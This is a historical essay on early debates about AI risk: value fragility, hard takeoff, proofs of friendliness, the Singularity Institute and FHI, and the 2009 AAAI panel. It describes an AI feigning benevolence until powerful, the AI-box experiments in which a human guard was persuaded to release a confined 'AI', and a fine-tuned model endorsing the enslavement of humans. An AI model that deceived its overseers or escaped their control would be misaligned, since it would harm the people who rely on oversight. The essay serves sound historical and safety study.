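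Even "win at chess" is harder to specify than it looks. Omohundro imagined that the robot counts its wins in an internal register. If the programmers tell it to maximize that number, it can ignore chess and increase the number directly, like a rat pressing a lever that stimulates its pleasure centre. He thought the programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they wanted to happen in the world. For human welfare, that definition would have to cover everything people care about. In a 2009 blog post, Yudkowsky gave boredom as an example of what might be left out. A machine that shared all our values except boredom might give us a single excellent experience, repeated for ever.

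Goertzel did not think human value was fragile. It has changed throughout history and already exists in many forms, and he expected it to keep evolving alongside AGI. He did think it was complex. He wrote that people grasp it mostly through practice and empathy and could not write it down as rules, so the best way to give it to an AGI would be to live with the machine and teach it. Goertzel would therefore let the chess robot's designers go ahead, provided they raised it properly and gave it a better goal than chess.

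Both sides used the word "fragile", but they were worried about different things. In Goertzel's version of the premise, an AGI starts with nearly human values and then rapidly drifts away from them. A LessWrong commenter said the main problem was instead the difficulty of giving a machine nearly human values in the first place, which most programmers underestimate and would try to get around with crude shortcuts. The variety of human cultures is a weak answer to this concern, because all of them fall within the tiny human circle on Yudkowsky's map.

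Another commenter defended Goertzel by citing the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape produced by a very short formula. The commenter argued that human ethics might likewise look complicated but rest on a few simple laws, and complained that Yudkowsky had given no argument against this. This was a fair point about the evidence in 2010, although nobody had found such laws after many centuries of moral philosophy.

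The two sides agreed more about how to make AGI safe than their tone suggested. Yudkowsky and colleagues also doubted that anyone could program in a fixed list of good intentions. They proposed that an AI might learn human values by watching people, asking them questions or scanning their brains. They also suggested telling it to follow the instructions people would give if they knew everything it knew. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's fuller version of this idea, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, was great science fiction and "incredibly infeasible". The two sides disagreed most about whether anyone should build a powerful learner before knowing that it would adopt the values it was taught.

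Later systems provide a good deal of evidence on this premise. Chatbots trained on human writing can discuss moral questions sensibly, and no programmer had to write out a definition of human welfare first. This makes Goertzel's hope of teaching values by example look more reasonable than it did in 2010. However, the Singularity Institute worried about what a machine would pursue, and a system can describe human values without acting on them.

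Trained values can also shift easily. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the people in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. A small change in training had made the model behave worse in general, which is roughly what "fragile" should mean. The result also suggests that the model had learned some general distinction between good and bad behaviour, which Goertzel could cite in support of his view.

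### A hard takeoff is likely

A badly designed chess robot that is no smarter than its owners is a nuisance, and they can switch it off. To threaten everyone, it would have to become much more capable than people before they could react.

Yudkowsky and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect this. First, most AI researchers thought that software, not hardware, was holding back powerful AI. If so, by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be plenty of cheap computers to run many copies of it at high speed. Second, they argued that humans are nowhere near the limit of intelligence. We are the "first and possibly dumbest" species able to build a technological civilisation, so there is no particular reason to expect machine intelligence to stop at our level.

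Yudkowsky adds in his chapter that Einstein and the village idiot are almost in the same place on a scale of intelligence that runs from an amoeba to a human, although people think of the difference between those two when they hear the word "intelligence". A machine moving up that scale might seem very stupid for decades and then pass both of them in quick succession. He also thought it a mistake to say that intelligence is no match for a gun, since it took intelligence to invent guns.

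He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement a machine makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9994 more, the series ends after about 1,700 improvements. If the average is 1.0006, the series can continue forever. The two machines would look almost identical to an observer, but only the second could improve explosively. The comparison shows how gradual progress could lead to a sudden change, but not which side of the threshold a real AI would be on or how long each round of improvement would take.

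Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this most fully in 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson, an economist, opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for inventing better tools. It plans to keep the best ones for itself, use them to improve one another, and eventually outgrow the rest of the world economy. Hanson asked whether anyone should invest in it.

He thought investors should be sceptical, because the plan was not new. In the 1960s, the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. The team invented the mouse and much else that people now use every day, but it did not take over the world. It still depended on thousands of things that other people made, and other people copied its ideas.

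Hanson accepted that AI might change the world quickly. The economy grew far faster after the invention of farming, and faster again after the industrial revolution, and he thought intelligent machines might cause another such jump, with the economy doubling in weeks or months instead of years. In the earlier cases, the first farmers and factory owners did well, but their neighbours soon adopted the same methods. He expected AI to develop in the same way, through very many modest improvements that competing groups would make and sell to or copy from one another. He doubted that a single machine in a basement could go unnoticed and take over the world within a month.

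Yudkowsky replied that economic history was the wrong guide, because farming and industry had given people better tools without changing their brains. He preferred to compare humans with chimpanzees. The two species are closely related and have similar brains, but only humans have reached the Moon, and chimpanzees did not share in humans' gains. He thought a machine that could improve its own ability to improve itself would get ahead of everyone else too quickly for them to copy it.

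Much of the disagreement was about what intelligence consists of. Hanson believed it is mostly content, the huge stock of particular things a mind knows. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing in facts about everyday life. Content takes a long time to build up, and its owners can trade it. Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture, the general design that lets a mind learn the content for itself. If a few deep insights about architecture are enough, one small team could have all of them while everyone else has none.

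Neither persuaded the other, and they debated the subject again in person in 2011. In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky restated the issue as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains for each unit of intelligence it puts into improving itself. He noted that hardly anyone had tried to formalize Good's idea.

Goertzel was between the two. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual, so people would have warning of the chess robot. Hanson would say that the robot could not get far ahead, because its neighbours would have equally good robots by then. The AAAI panel of leading AI researchers had also been sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

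The economist Bryan Caplan, responding to Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016), reached almost the same conclusion by a different argument. He called the fact that AI is not automatically nice a "flimsy reason to worry", since no creature or group, including humanity, is automatically nice. He found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerous, mainly because governments would deliberately build them that way, but this scared him no more than the nasty governments that already exist. The comparison works if an AI has about as much power as a government, but after a hard takeoff it may have far more, with nothing else strong enough to restrain it.

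But slow progress would not remove the danger. One LessWrong commenter imagined several AIs improving themselves at the same time. Each could stop at every step to check that its next version had the same goals, but checking takes time, so the least careful would win. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an even slower route, in which people hand over more and more decisions to machines because the machines make them better and more cheaply, until taking the decisions back becomes very difficult. Neither possibility depends on a sudden local takeoff, so Hanson's case against such a takeoff does not rule them out.

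The evidence since then has so far fit Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. AI has improved over years, several rival companies have reached similar levels within months of one another, and all have needed enormous amounts of money and hardware. The evidence on content and architecture is mixed. Cyc's hand-typed facts never produced an AGI, and the systems that did become broadly capable used a general learning method, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But they also needed to learn from a vast amount of human writing, which is a form of content.

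By 2026, AI was writing much of the code at the companies that develop it and doing a growing share of their research. This is an early form of Good's loop, with people still in it. Nobody has seen what happens when people are no longer needed, so the gradual progress so far is only weak evidence about how fast AI would improve after that.

### A takeoff from an unproven design ends badly

Suppose the chess robot's builders gave it kinder goals and it behaved well in every test. The Singularity Institute thought the builders should still be afraid, for two reasons.

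Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted something closer to proof than to testing, for two reasons. First, good behaviour in a weak machine does not prove much. They warned that an unsafe AI might "actively mimic safe benevolence" until it was powerful, because its makers would destroy it if they knew its real goals. Second, a takeoff involves so many changes that even a tiny risk of error in each one adds up. They imagined a machine making a million successive alterations to its own code without a single catastrophic mistake. If each alteration had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the goals would survive all of them only about 37% of the time.

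They agreed that nobody could prove everything would turn out well, but they hoped for a guarantee about what the machine is trying to do and how it rewrites itself. Nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Yudkowsky's chapter similarly argues that bridge engineers cannot predict whether an arbitrary heap of steel will hold 30 tons, but they can choose a design that they know will. He feared that AI researchers would instead be like alchemists, with a program that worked and no idea why, and that they would take its friendliness on trust. He wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI was not deadly in itself, as long as researchers were aware that they didn't know how.

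Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how a takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would end. He thought the odds probably depended on features of the machine that nobody yet understood. He was more confident that the proposed remedy, a proof that the AGI would be friendly, would not work. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists revise from time to time. It also needs an exact definition of "friendly", which nobody has. He added that no proof could rule out outside dangers such as hostile aliens. He also suspected that any general intelligence running on affordable hardware would be unpredictable to some degree. His own theoretical design, GOLEM, might keep its original goals as it rewrote itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

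Even if Goertzel was right about all of this, he had shown only that nobody can guarantee a machine's safety, and machines without that guarantee could still be deadly. One LessWrong commenter made roughly this point, replying that a doubtful plan does not become good just because you have no plan you know to be good. Another answered that a plan with some chance of working is better than a perfect plan with none, and that a team searching for a proof might lose the race to a team that wasn't. A third thought this was a false choice, since there were many options between hoping for the best and waiting for a complete proof, and AI researchers at the time were taking no precautions at all.

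Goertzel's alternative was for researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their intelligence. They would use the results to develop a theory of how such minds behave. Humanity could then decide together whether to go ahead with a superhuman machine, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world and keep dangerous technologies in check. He thought that most AI researchers would find this plan sensible, and that waiting would also harm people, because advanced AGI could cure diseases. His critics had accused him of risking a Holocaust, and he replied that people who avoided building beneficial AGI were "killing my grandma".

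Critics of the plan objected that one of the toddler-level AIs might rapidly improve itself while still in the laboratory. Several programmers in the LessWrong thread could hardly believe that anyone was arguing against testing software. Others answered that this program might be unsafe to run even once. One commenter suggested a compromise in which researchers would let an AI propose improvements to its own code but not install them until they had a proof that the result was safe. He thought this might even be faster, because the AI could help find the proof.

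Whether Goertzel's plan is prudent or reckless therefore depends mostly on the speed of a takeoff. Researchers can learn from early AGIs and stop in time if an AGI has to become obviously brilliant before a takeoff can start, but if a takeoff can come without warning, the experiment itself may cause the disaster. Goertzel's own greatest fear was that "nasty humans" would use early AGIs for massive destruction, which could happen however fast or slow the takeoff was.

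No AI has yet gone through a hard takeoff, so later evidence does not directly show how one would end. AI companies have since done more or less what Goertzel recommended. They build systems they cannot prove safe, test them, publish some of what they find, and build the next ones. They have found many faults this way and corrected some of them. But if a machine might behave well only because it is still weak, passing those tests does not show that it is safe.

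### The missing written argument

Goertzel was most annoyed that he had to reconstruct the argument at all. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and he asked readers to send him a link if a clear statement existed. When he asked people from the Singularity Institute, they told him he would find the reasoning in Yudkowsky's blog posts if he studied them long enough. He found this odd for a group so devoted to rationality.

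LessWrong readers looked for a link to the argument Goertzel wanted. The closest anyone could offer was Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, but one reader searched its 44 pages and found little that resembled the argument. Someone then suggested a December 2008 blog post called *What I Think, If Not Why*, but admitted that, as the title indicates, it gave conclusions without the reasons for them. Others said that anyone who had read enough could find all the parts of the argument, and one thought that a murky argument at least gave critics less to attack.

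Goertzel also complained that people at the institute weakened their claim when he challenged it. By his account, Salamon told the Rutgers students that a superhuman AGI built without a theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. After he made his point about random minds, she said that the risk was at least not zero, and that with so much at stake it was better to be safe than sorry. He reported having much the same conversation with several other people from the institute over the years. The weaker claim does not show that he should stop work. As a LessWrong commenter observed, you could use "it might happen, and it would be terrible" to demand unlimited spending on protection from murderous aliens or killer vacuum cleaners.

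In the 2012 dialogue, Goertzel asked the institute to give a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea, repudiate it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser agreed with much of the complaint. He said the idea was commonly held at the institute but that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least to his satisfaction. The philosopher David Chalmers had written a careful paper on the singularity after speaking at the 2009 Summit, and Muehlhauser wished Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written one like it ten years earlier. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the arguments properly.

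AI researchers who had never met Yudkowsky needed a written-out case to judge the strong claim. Without one, they could read hundreds of blog posts, trust people they had no particular reason to trust, or ignore the matter. The claim could still be true without a written case, and Goertzel admitted that he was relying on intuitions too.

Later statements of the argument were more orderly, but they defended different claims. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, published in a physics journal at the end of 2014, argues for the weak claim that AGI may pose a catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky restated the strong claim in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that a sufficiently capable system would have little difficulty becoming independent of human infrastructure. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* argues that disaster is likely if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific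 countermeasures. That is still a strong claim, but it no longer requires anyone to prove a design safe.

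## The groups founded to reduce the risk

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser admitted that the Singularity Institute, then almost twelve years old, had never published a clear, formal argument for its central claim. The institute's history helps explain why. Its founders had meant to build a superhuman AI themselves, and when they later tried to persuade other people of the danger, they did so mostly through conferences and blogs.

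### From building an AI to warning about one

At first Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the singularity. In March 1999 he started a mailing list for "Singularitarians", to help them with "the common goal of reaching the Singularity". On 1 January 2000, aged 20, he posted an essay called *The Plan to Singularity*. These dates come from Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which is based largely on archived web pages and tax forms. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel incorporated the institute in the state of Georgia on 27 July 2000, and they gave its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

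The word "Friendly" was in use from the start, but Yudkowsky was still working out how important friendliness was. According to Rice, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long document on how to design an AI with benevolent goals. A month later the institute began work on Flare, a programming language intended for writing such an AI, but it cancelled the project in 2003.

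Yudkowsky also tried to find out whether people could keep a dangerous AI locked up. In March 2002 he played the part of an AI confined to a sealed computer, while Nathan Russell played a gatekeeper who could let it out or refuse. Russell let it out. David McFadzean did the same that July, and so did Carl Shulman in August 2005. These results are some evidence that a clever talker can get past a human guard, since Yudkowsky was presumably less persuasive than a superintelligence would be. But three people are a tiny sample, and they all knew that nothing terrible would happen if they gave in. (Shulman went on to write papers for the institute.)

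In April 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to another of his mailing lists that the institute needed an executive director and some bright programmers. He was also planning a book about rationality, which he hoped would attract talented people. The institute still intended to write an AI but did not have the staff.

The institute's tax forms suggest that its purpose changed more slowly and less completely than short histories often describe. *Timeline of AI safety* says its mission evolved from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an old Wikipedia article, dates the new focus to 2005. But the original purpose stayed on the tax forms until 2006, and in 2007 the institute still described itself as "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". In 2010 it first described its job as developing "the theory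 and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, encouraging a community of researchers, and otherwise improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology.

In April 2011, the Singularity Institute still had not given up on building an AGI. Its *Research Areas* (2011) divided the institute's work into phases, with mathematical theory in the first and "System Design and Implementation" mostly in the second. Theory came first because the institute required a proof of safety before it could start programming. In the meantime, it had to worry about everyone else who was programming without such a proof, and it could warn other people about the risk.

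The same fear affected what it published. Between 2005 and 2007, Yudkowsky worked with Marcello Herreshoff, Nick Hay and Peter de Blanc on mathematical problems that a Friendly AI would raise, such as how a program can reason about itself. They published almost none of this work, partly because they did not want to speed up AGI research before safety research had caught up. The policy was consistent with their beliefs, but it gave outsiders little technical work to judge them by.

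### The Summits and the visiting fellows

The institute began to look like an ordinary charity after it hired Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, much closer to wealthy people interested in technology. The following winter, Peter Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined its board of advisors.

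The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, and admission was free. The institute founded it in cooperation with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a review of the institute's tax forms by LessWrong reader Brandon Reinhart. Kurzweil's involvement may be one reason reporters found it so hard to separate the institute's views from his, even though the institute rejected his forecasts of specific dates.

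The Summit became an annual event, held next in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, a large sum for such a small organisation, but registration fees and sponsorship grew along with the costs, and the 2010 Summit made a surplus. Reinhart thought this a significant achievement because the institute could now spread its message without spending donors' money. He admitted that the benefits of a conference are hard to measure, since most come later, when an attendee makes a donation or changes career.

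Although Emerson's institute warned about careless AGI projects, it also supported people who were building AGI. In September 2007 it made Ben Goertzel its director of research, and it gave the initial funding for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, which many of the institute's own supporters thought careless. While he was director, Goertzel ran OpenCog and organised the 2008 and 2009 AGI conferences, where researchers compared their designs for general intelligence. He left in 2010, the year he published his attack on the Scary Idea.

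Emerson stepped down in early 2009, and Michael Vassar became president that February. That year the institute started its Visiting Fellows Program, which brought people to California for several weeks at a time to write papers and work on other projects. By 2011 its website listed 27 fellows, who had studied at places including Harvard, Cambridge and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. One of them, de Blanc, wrote a paper on the mathematics of expected utility in an idealised AI. Rice describes the programme as an important source of later researchers, which may have mattered more than the papers. It also let the institute try people out before paying them a salary.

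Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. He later said that he was uncomfortable asking people to donate at first, because "I could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty". Under his leadership the institute published its first strategic plan and set up its first donor database, more than ten years after it began accepting donations.

### Money, staff and a theft

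The institute took in $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009 and paid salaries to three people in each year, according to Kaj Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011), a LessWrong post Sotala wrote to help decide where to donate. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in its database of American charities, shows 2010 revenue of $914,898 and spending of $644,669, taken directly from the tax filing. Donations made up 83% of the revenue, and nearly all the rest came from programmes, which in practice meant the Summit. In 2011 the institute spent slightly more than the $946,356 it received.

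Yudkowsky's salary was one of the largest expenses. The 2009 form listed it as about $95,000, though he explained that the payroll company had mistakenly included an extra month. Reinhart had guessed $70,000 and thought the real figure was reasonable because Yudkowsky could have earned more as a software developer.

Reinhart had also expected to find many small donors, and decided that he "must have been out to lunch". Louie Helm, who coordinated the institute's fundraising, replied that its page on a Facebook charity site had raised only $9,606.01, which put it behind Romania Animal Rescue. In 2007 three men gave $323,000 between them: Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The institute's savings would not have covered a year of spending, so it would have had to shrink if a few rich people had lost interest.

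In November 2009 Amy Willey, an intern who had been at the institute for about two months, noticed that money was missing. A former contractor had stolen $118,803, almost a fifth of that year's revenue. The institute pressed criminal charges, gave board members online access to its bank accounts, and made Willey its chief compliance officer by the end of the year. One LessWrong commenter found it "totally embarrassing" that an organisation devoted to existential risk had failed to protect itself from a risk as ordinary as theft. That was a little unfair, because small charities often have weak financial controls, but the theft did show how amateurish the institute still was in its tenth year.

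In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and other staff at the institute. He asked for a list of everything it was doing. According to his published notes (Karnofsky 2011), the first item was Vassar's plan to assemble a panel of experts on popular but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition. Several LessWrong readers who saw the notes did not understand how nutrition was related to AI.

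The staff told Karnofsky that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had become a donor after spending several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and not finding one. Tallinn and Edwin Evans had just matched donations up to $125,000. Karnofsky thought a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind, but he saw "little in the way of achievements" that he would call impressive. Tallinn's search is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few AI researchers had studied the argument closely enough to have a rebuttal ready.

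### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

In 2003 Yudkowsky had wanted to find talented people, and he later found them through a blog, before he had a book. Robin Hanson launched Overcoming Bias, a group blog about mistakes in reasoning and how to avoid them, in November 2006. Hanson was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which counted the blog as part of its outreach. Yudkowsky was soon posting there almost every day. By April 2009 he had written about a million words, on subjects from probability to quantum mechanics, and readers came to call these posts the Sequences.

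Most of the posts were about how to think, and many did not mention AI at all. Yudkowsky wrote about thinking because he believed that humanity would get only one attempt at a self-improving AI, so the people working on it would have to reason unusually well in advance rather than learn by trial and error. Readers who had absorbed the Sequences would also be more likely to accept an argument that sounded like science fiction, provided that every step seemed sound. A sceptic could say that the Sequences' million words prepared readers to believe Yudkowsky.

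In February 2009 he started LessWrong, using his old posts as its first material, and Overcoming Bias later became Hanson's personal blog. Anyone could post on LessWrong, comment, and vote on others' writing. It had received more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010, according to Sotala, citing Google Analytics. Many of the visiting fellows first heard of the institute there.

In February 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. It became his most popular recruiting tool. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 told the institute that they had first come across it through the story.

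Both institutes claimed credit for LessWrong. Sotala was not sure what the Oxford group had contributed, and a commenter answered that it was mostly an endorsement, a link and Hanson's writing. But an Oxford research institute's endorsement probably mattered a good deal to newcomers.

LessWrong also produced some of the institute's most careful critics. Reinhart had no connection with the institute when he downloaded eight years of its tax forms and corrected a $4.86 error in one of them. In the end he decided to donate more than he had originally pledged. Sotala's comparison favoured the institute's rival in Oxford, and LessWrong readers gave it a friendly reception. The forum was less useful for reaching people who did not already read it. One commenter on Sotala's post said academic papers had an advantage over the Sequences and the Harry Potter story because other people could cite them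 "and be taken seriously".

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom had the academic respectability that Yudkowsky lacked, and he owed much of it to one donor. In 2005 James Martin, a wealthy author of computing textbooks, gave Oxford University more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of the gift paid for Bostrom's new institute, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, an account of how the institute began. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* confirms that the institute was founded in 2005, and adds that the school, which Martin's money created, funded it directly until 2012.

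The University of Oxford initially approved the Future of Humanity Institute for only three years. In October 2005 the institute's website announced that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Anders Sandberg, a researcher there from its early years until it closed, describes daily work that fell far short of this. The institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs and other technologies to improve healthy people. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the institute then had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that they felt obliged to write papers other academics would recognise as normal. They sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to bring in money.

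The Oxford institute was about as small as the one in California. Its first-year budget was £203,665. A commenter on Sotala's post roughly estimated its 2008–09 budget at £462,000, then about $711,000. The commenter doubled the £231,000 it had received in donations, because its annual report said that donors provided roughly half of its money. The Oxford group also depended on a few people. One unnamed philanthropist gave £161,308 of that £231,000, and most of the other half of the budget came from Martin's school. For about half of the period from 2008 to 2010, Bostrom and Sandberg were the only research staff, with one researcher on maternity leave and another post unfilled.

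The Future of Humanity Institute's biggest event of the decade was a conference on global catastrophic risks, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. AI was one of several subjects, and Yudkowsky was among the speakers. In an informal survey, the organisers asked participants to estimate the chances of various disasters before 2100. That year Oxford University Press also published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Martin Rees wrote the foreword, despite his low opinion of Kurzweil's and Vinge's forecasts.

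AI was easy to overlook in the project. The Future of Humanity Institute's website for the conference and book introduced the subject with a list of possible catastrophes that left out AI, though it ranged from volcanic eruptions and pandemics to worldwide tyranny and economic collapse. But the project's breadth helped Yudkowsky. A famous university press published his chapter on AI alongside chapters on dangers that people already took seriously, and readers who would never have visited his website could find it in a library.

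AI became a main subject at Oxford almost by accident. Bostrom and his colleagues had discussed its dangers for years without making them a core part of their research. In 2009 he began a book about existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI grew until he made it a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. The institute held its first conference specifically about AI in January 2011, and Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk there. Later that year, on Sandberg's account, the institute hired its first technical AI safety researcher, Stuart Armstrong. It was the best-known academic centre for the study of AI risk, and it had existed for more than five years by then.

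### The Lifeboat Foundation

The Lifeboat Foundation, whose president was Eric Klien, was another group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Each year it gave a Guardian Award to a respected scientist or public figure who had warned of future dangers and encouraged people to prevent them. The 2007 award went to Martin for the Future of Humanity Institute's work on global catastrophic risks and future technologies, according to *Lifeboat Foundation names James Martin 2007 Guardian Award Winner* (2007) on Kurzweil's news site, KurzweilAI.

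An award like this is an inexpensive form of advocacy that draws attention to a cause by attaching a respectable name to it. Lifeboat honoured the man who had paid for the research that Bostrom and his colleagues did. The award also shows how closely connected these groups were, since one small group praised another's patron on a website belonging to a co-founder of a third group's conference.

### How the groups differed

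Both institutes did research and tried to change people's minds, but they addressed different audiences. Sotala counted what each had produced between 2008 and 2010. The Oxford group's report highlighted 22 journal articles, and the group's staff had written 34 chapters for academic books and given 95 talks. They had advised 23 organisations or events, including the UK Home Office and a Stockholm insurance company. The Singularity Institute had 15 papers on its website, and other authors had cited only one of them, once.

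This comparison makes the Singularity Institute look worse than it was. Papers from 2010 had had little time to attract citations by September 2011. Sotala also thought the Sequences might have more influence than all the papers from both institutes combined, though he had no way to measure that influence. Still, the Singularity Institute was mainly an advocacy group that kept most of its research private, and in its first decade it published very little that other specialists could check and build on.

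The Singularity Institute focused almost entirely on AI. Its Summits covered brain implants and self-driving cars, and Vassar had his panel on nutrition, but the danger from AGI was supposed to be the reason for all of it. The Oxford institute's interests were much wider. Its 22 highlighted articles had received 59 citations, 39 of them for a single paper on cognitive enhancement. Lifeboat's award was also for work on catastrophes in general. Given their staff numbers and range of subjects, the two institutes probably paid fewer than five people in 2009 to work mainly on the dangers of AGI.

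The groups also had different attitudes to building AGI. None of the Oxford institute's mission statements from 2005 to 2011 mentions creating an AI. Its stated goal in 2011 was to "clarify the choices that will shape humanity's long-term future", which did not commit it to supporting or opposing AGI. Lifeboat's award to Martin does not indicate what the foundation thought about building AGI.

The Singularity Institute wanted AGI built, provided that the builders could first prove it friendly, and some of its supporters expected the institute to build it. In the comments on Reinhart's review, one LessWrong reader complained that the institute planned to develop, in secret and without outside criticism, an AI that would take over the world. He was less afraid of an AI made by ordinary careful programmers than of a "Friendly" one that worked as designed and then ruled the universe forever according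 to a mistaken idea of what was good.

Another reader replied with estimates. He gave the institute a 10% chance of building AGI first, and put the chance that the AI would be unfriendly at 80% if the institute built it and more than 99% if anyone else did. If the first AGI decides humanity's future, these estimates imply a less than 3% chance that things go well, and at least two-thirds of that chance comes from the institute. He had no data for any of the three figures, but they show how someone could think the institute was worth funding while expecting it to lose the race, and to get the design wrong even if it won.

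## What leading AI researchers concluded at Asilomar in 2009

In 2008 AAAI, the main professional body for AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its 25 members considered, among other things, whether people might one day lose control of intelligent machines. The Singularity Institute had been trying for years to interest researchers in this question. The panel's short interim report is the clearest record of what prominent researchers thought about the question at the time, although it includes almost none of their reasons.

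### The panel and its members

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz told the New York Times that researchers would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people very concerned about intelligent machines. Like Martin Rees, he compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture. Panel members Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz intended the study as "a largely field-internal reflection".

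AAAI was more open-minded in its instructions to the panel than Horvitz was in his remark about the Rapture. It asked the members to consider the prospect of machines that matched or surpassed human intelligence, respond to concerns about losing control of them, and address both "the myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties. The instructions mentioned films and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but also I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge's singularity, so Horvitz knew that the idea had a history outside fiction.

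The panel's members included the machine learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won the 2005 robot race across the Nevada desert. They worked in three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on the pace of progress and the control of AI, Milind Tambe chaired the one on shorter-term disruptive advances, and David Waltz chaired the one on ethics and law.

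After several months of emails and phone calls, they met at the Asilomar conference grounds on the Californian coast. AAAI's photograph of the meeting is dated 21–22 February 2009 and names 19 people. The New York Times gave the date as 25 February, and AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of a Stanford project that grew out of the panel, describes a three-day meeting. AAAI organised the event, so its dates are probably right. Grosz and Stone are not among the 19 in the photograph, so their later accounts of the panel may be partly second-hand.

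### What the interim report concluded

The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, in August 2009. They wrote that the panelists were enthusiastic about AI and expected it to do much good in areas such as healthcare, transport and education. McAllester's subgroup thought the public, science fiction writers and futurists dwelt too much on radical outcomes and overlooked more ordinary opportunities and problems.

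They used "radical outcomes" to mean both utopia and catastrophe, associating utopia with Ray Kurzweil and catastrophe with "popular novels and movies" about robots that escape human control. Someone who read only this report would not have learned that anyone had argued in non-fiction that AI could cause a catastrophe. By then Stephen Omohundro had presented his paper on AI drives at an academic conference, and Oxford University Press had published Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter. The panelists may have read both, because the chairs mention a review of earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, without naming any of the works.

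The panelists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Someone could reject the first two and still expect the third, because people could lose control gradually by handing over more and more decisions to machines. The chairs recorded the panel's scepticism but didn't explain the reasons for it.

They come closest to giving a reason later in the report, where they remark that AI scientists themselves found the field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Slow progress was a good reason to think that AGI was a long way off in 2009, but it has no bearing on whether an AGI would be safe once someone built it, which was the subject of Omohundro's argument.

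The panel's chairs wrote of "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" without giving a number or a timeframe. A panelist who saw a one-in-a-million chance that machines would ever escape control could have endorsed that phrase, and so could one who saw a one-in-twenty chance within a century, although the second would have had a strong reason to start work on the problem.

### Whether the recommendations fit together

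The panel wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do, to reduce surprises. Some panelists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

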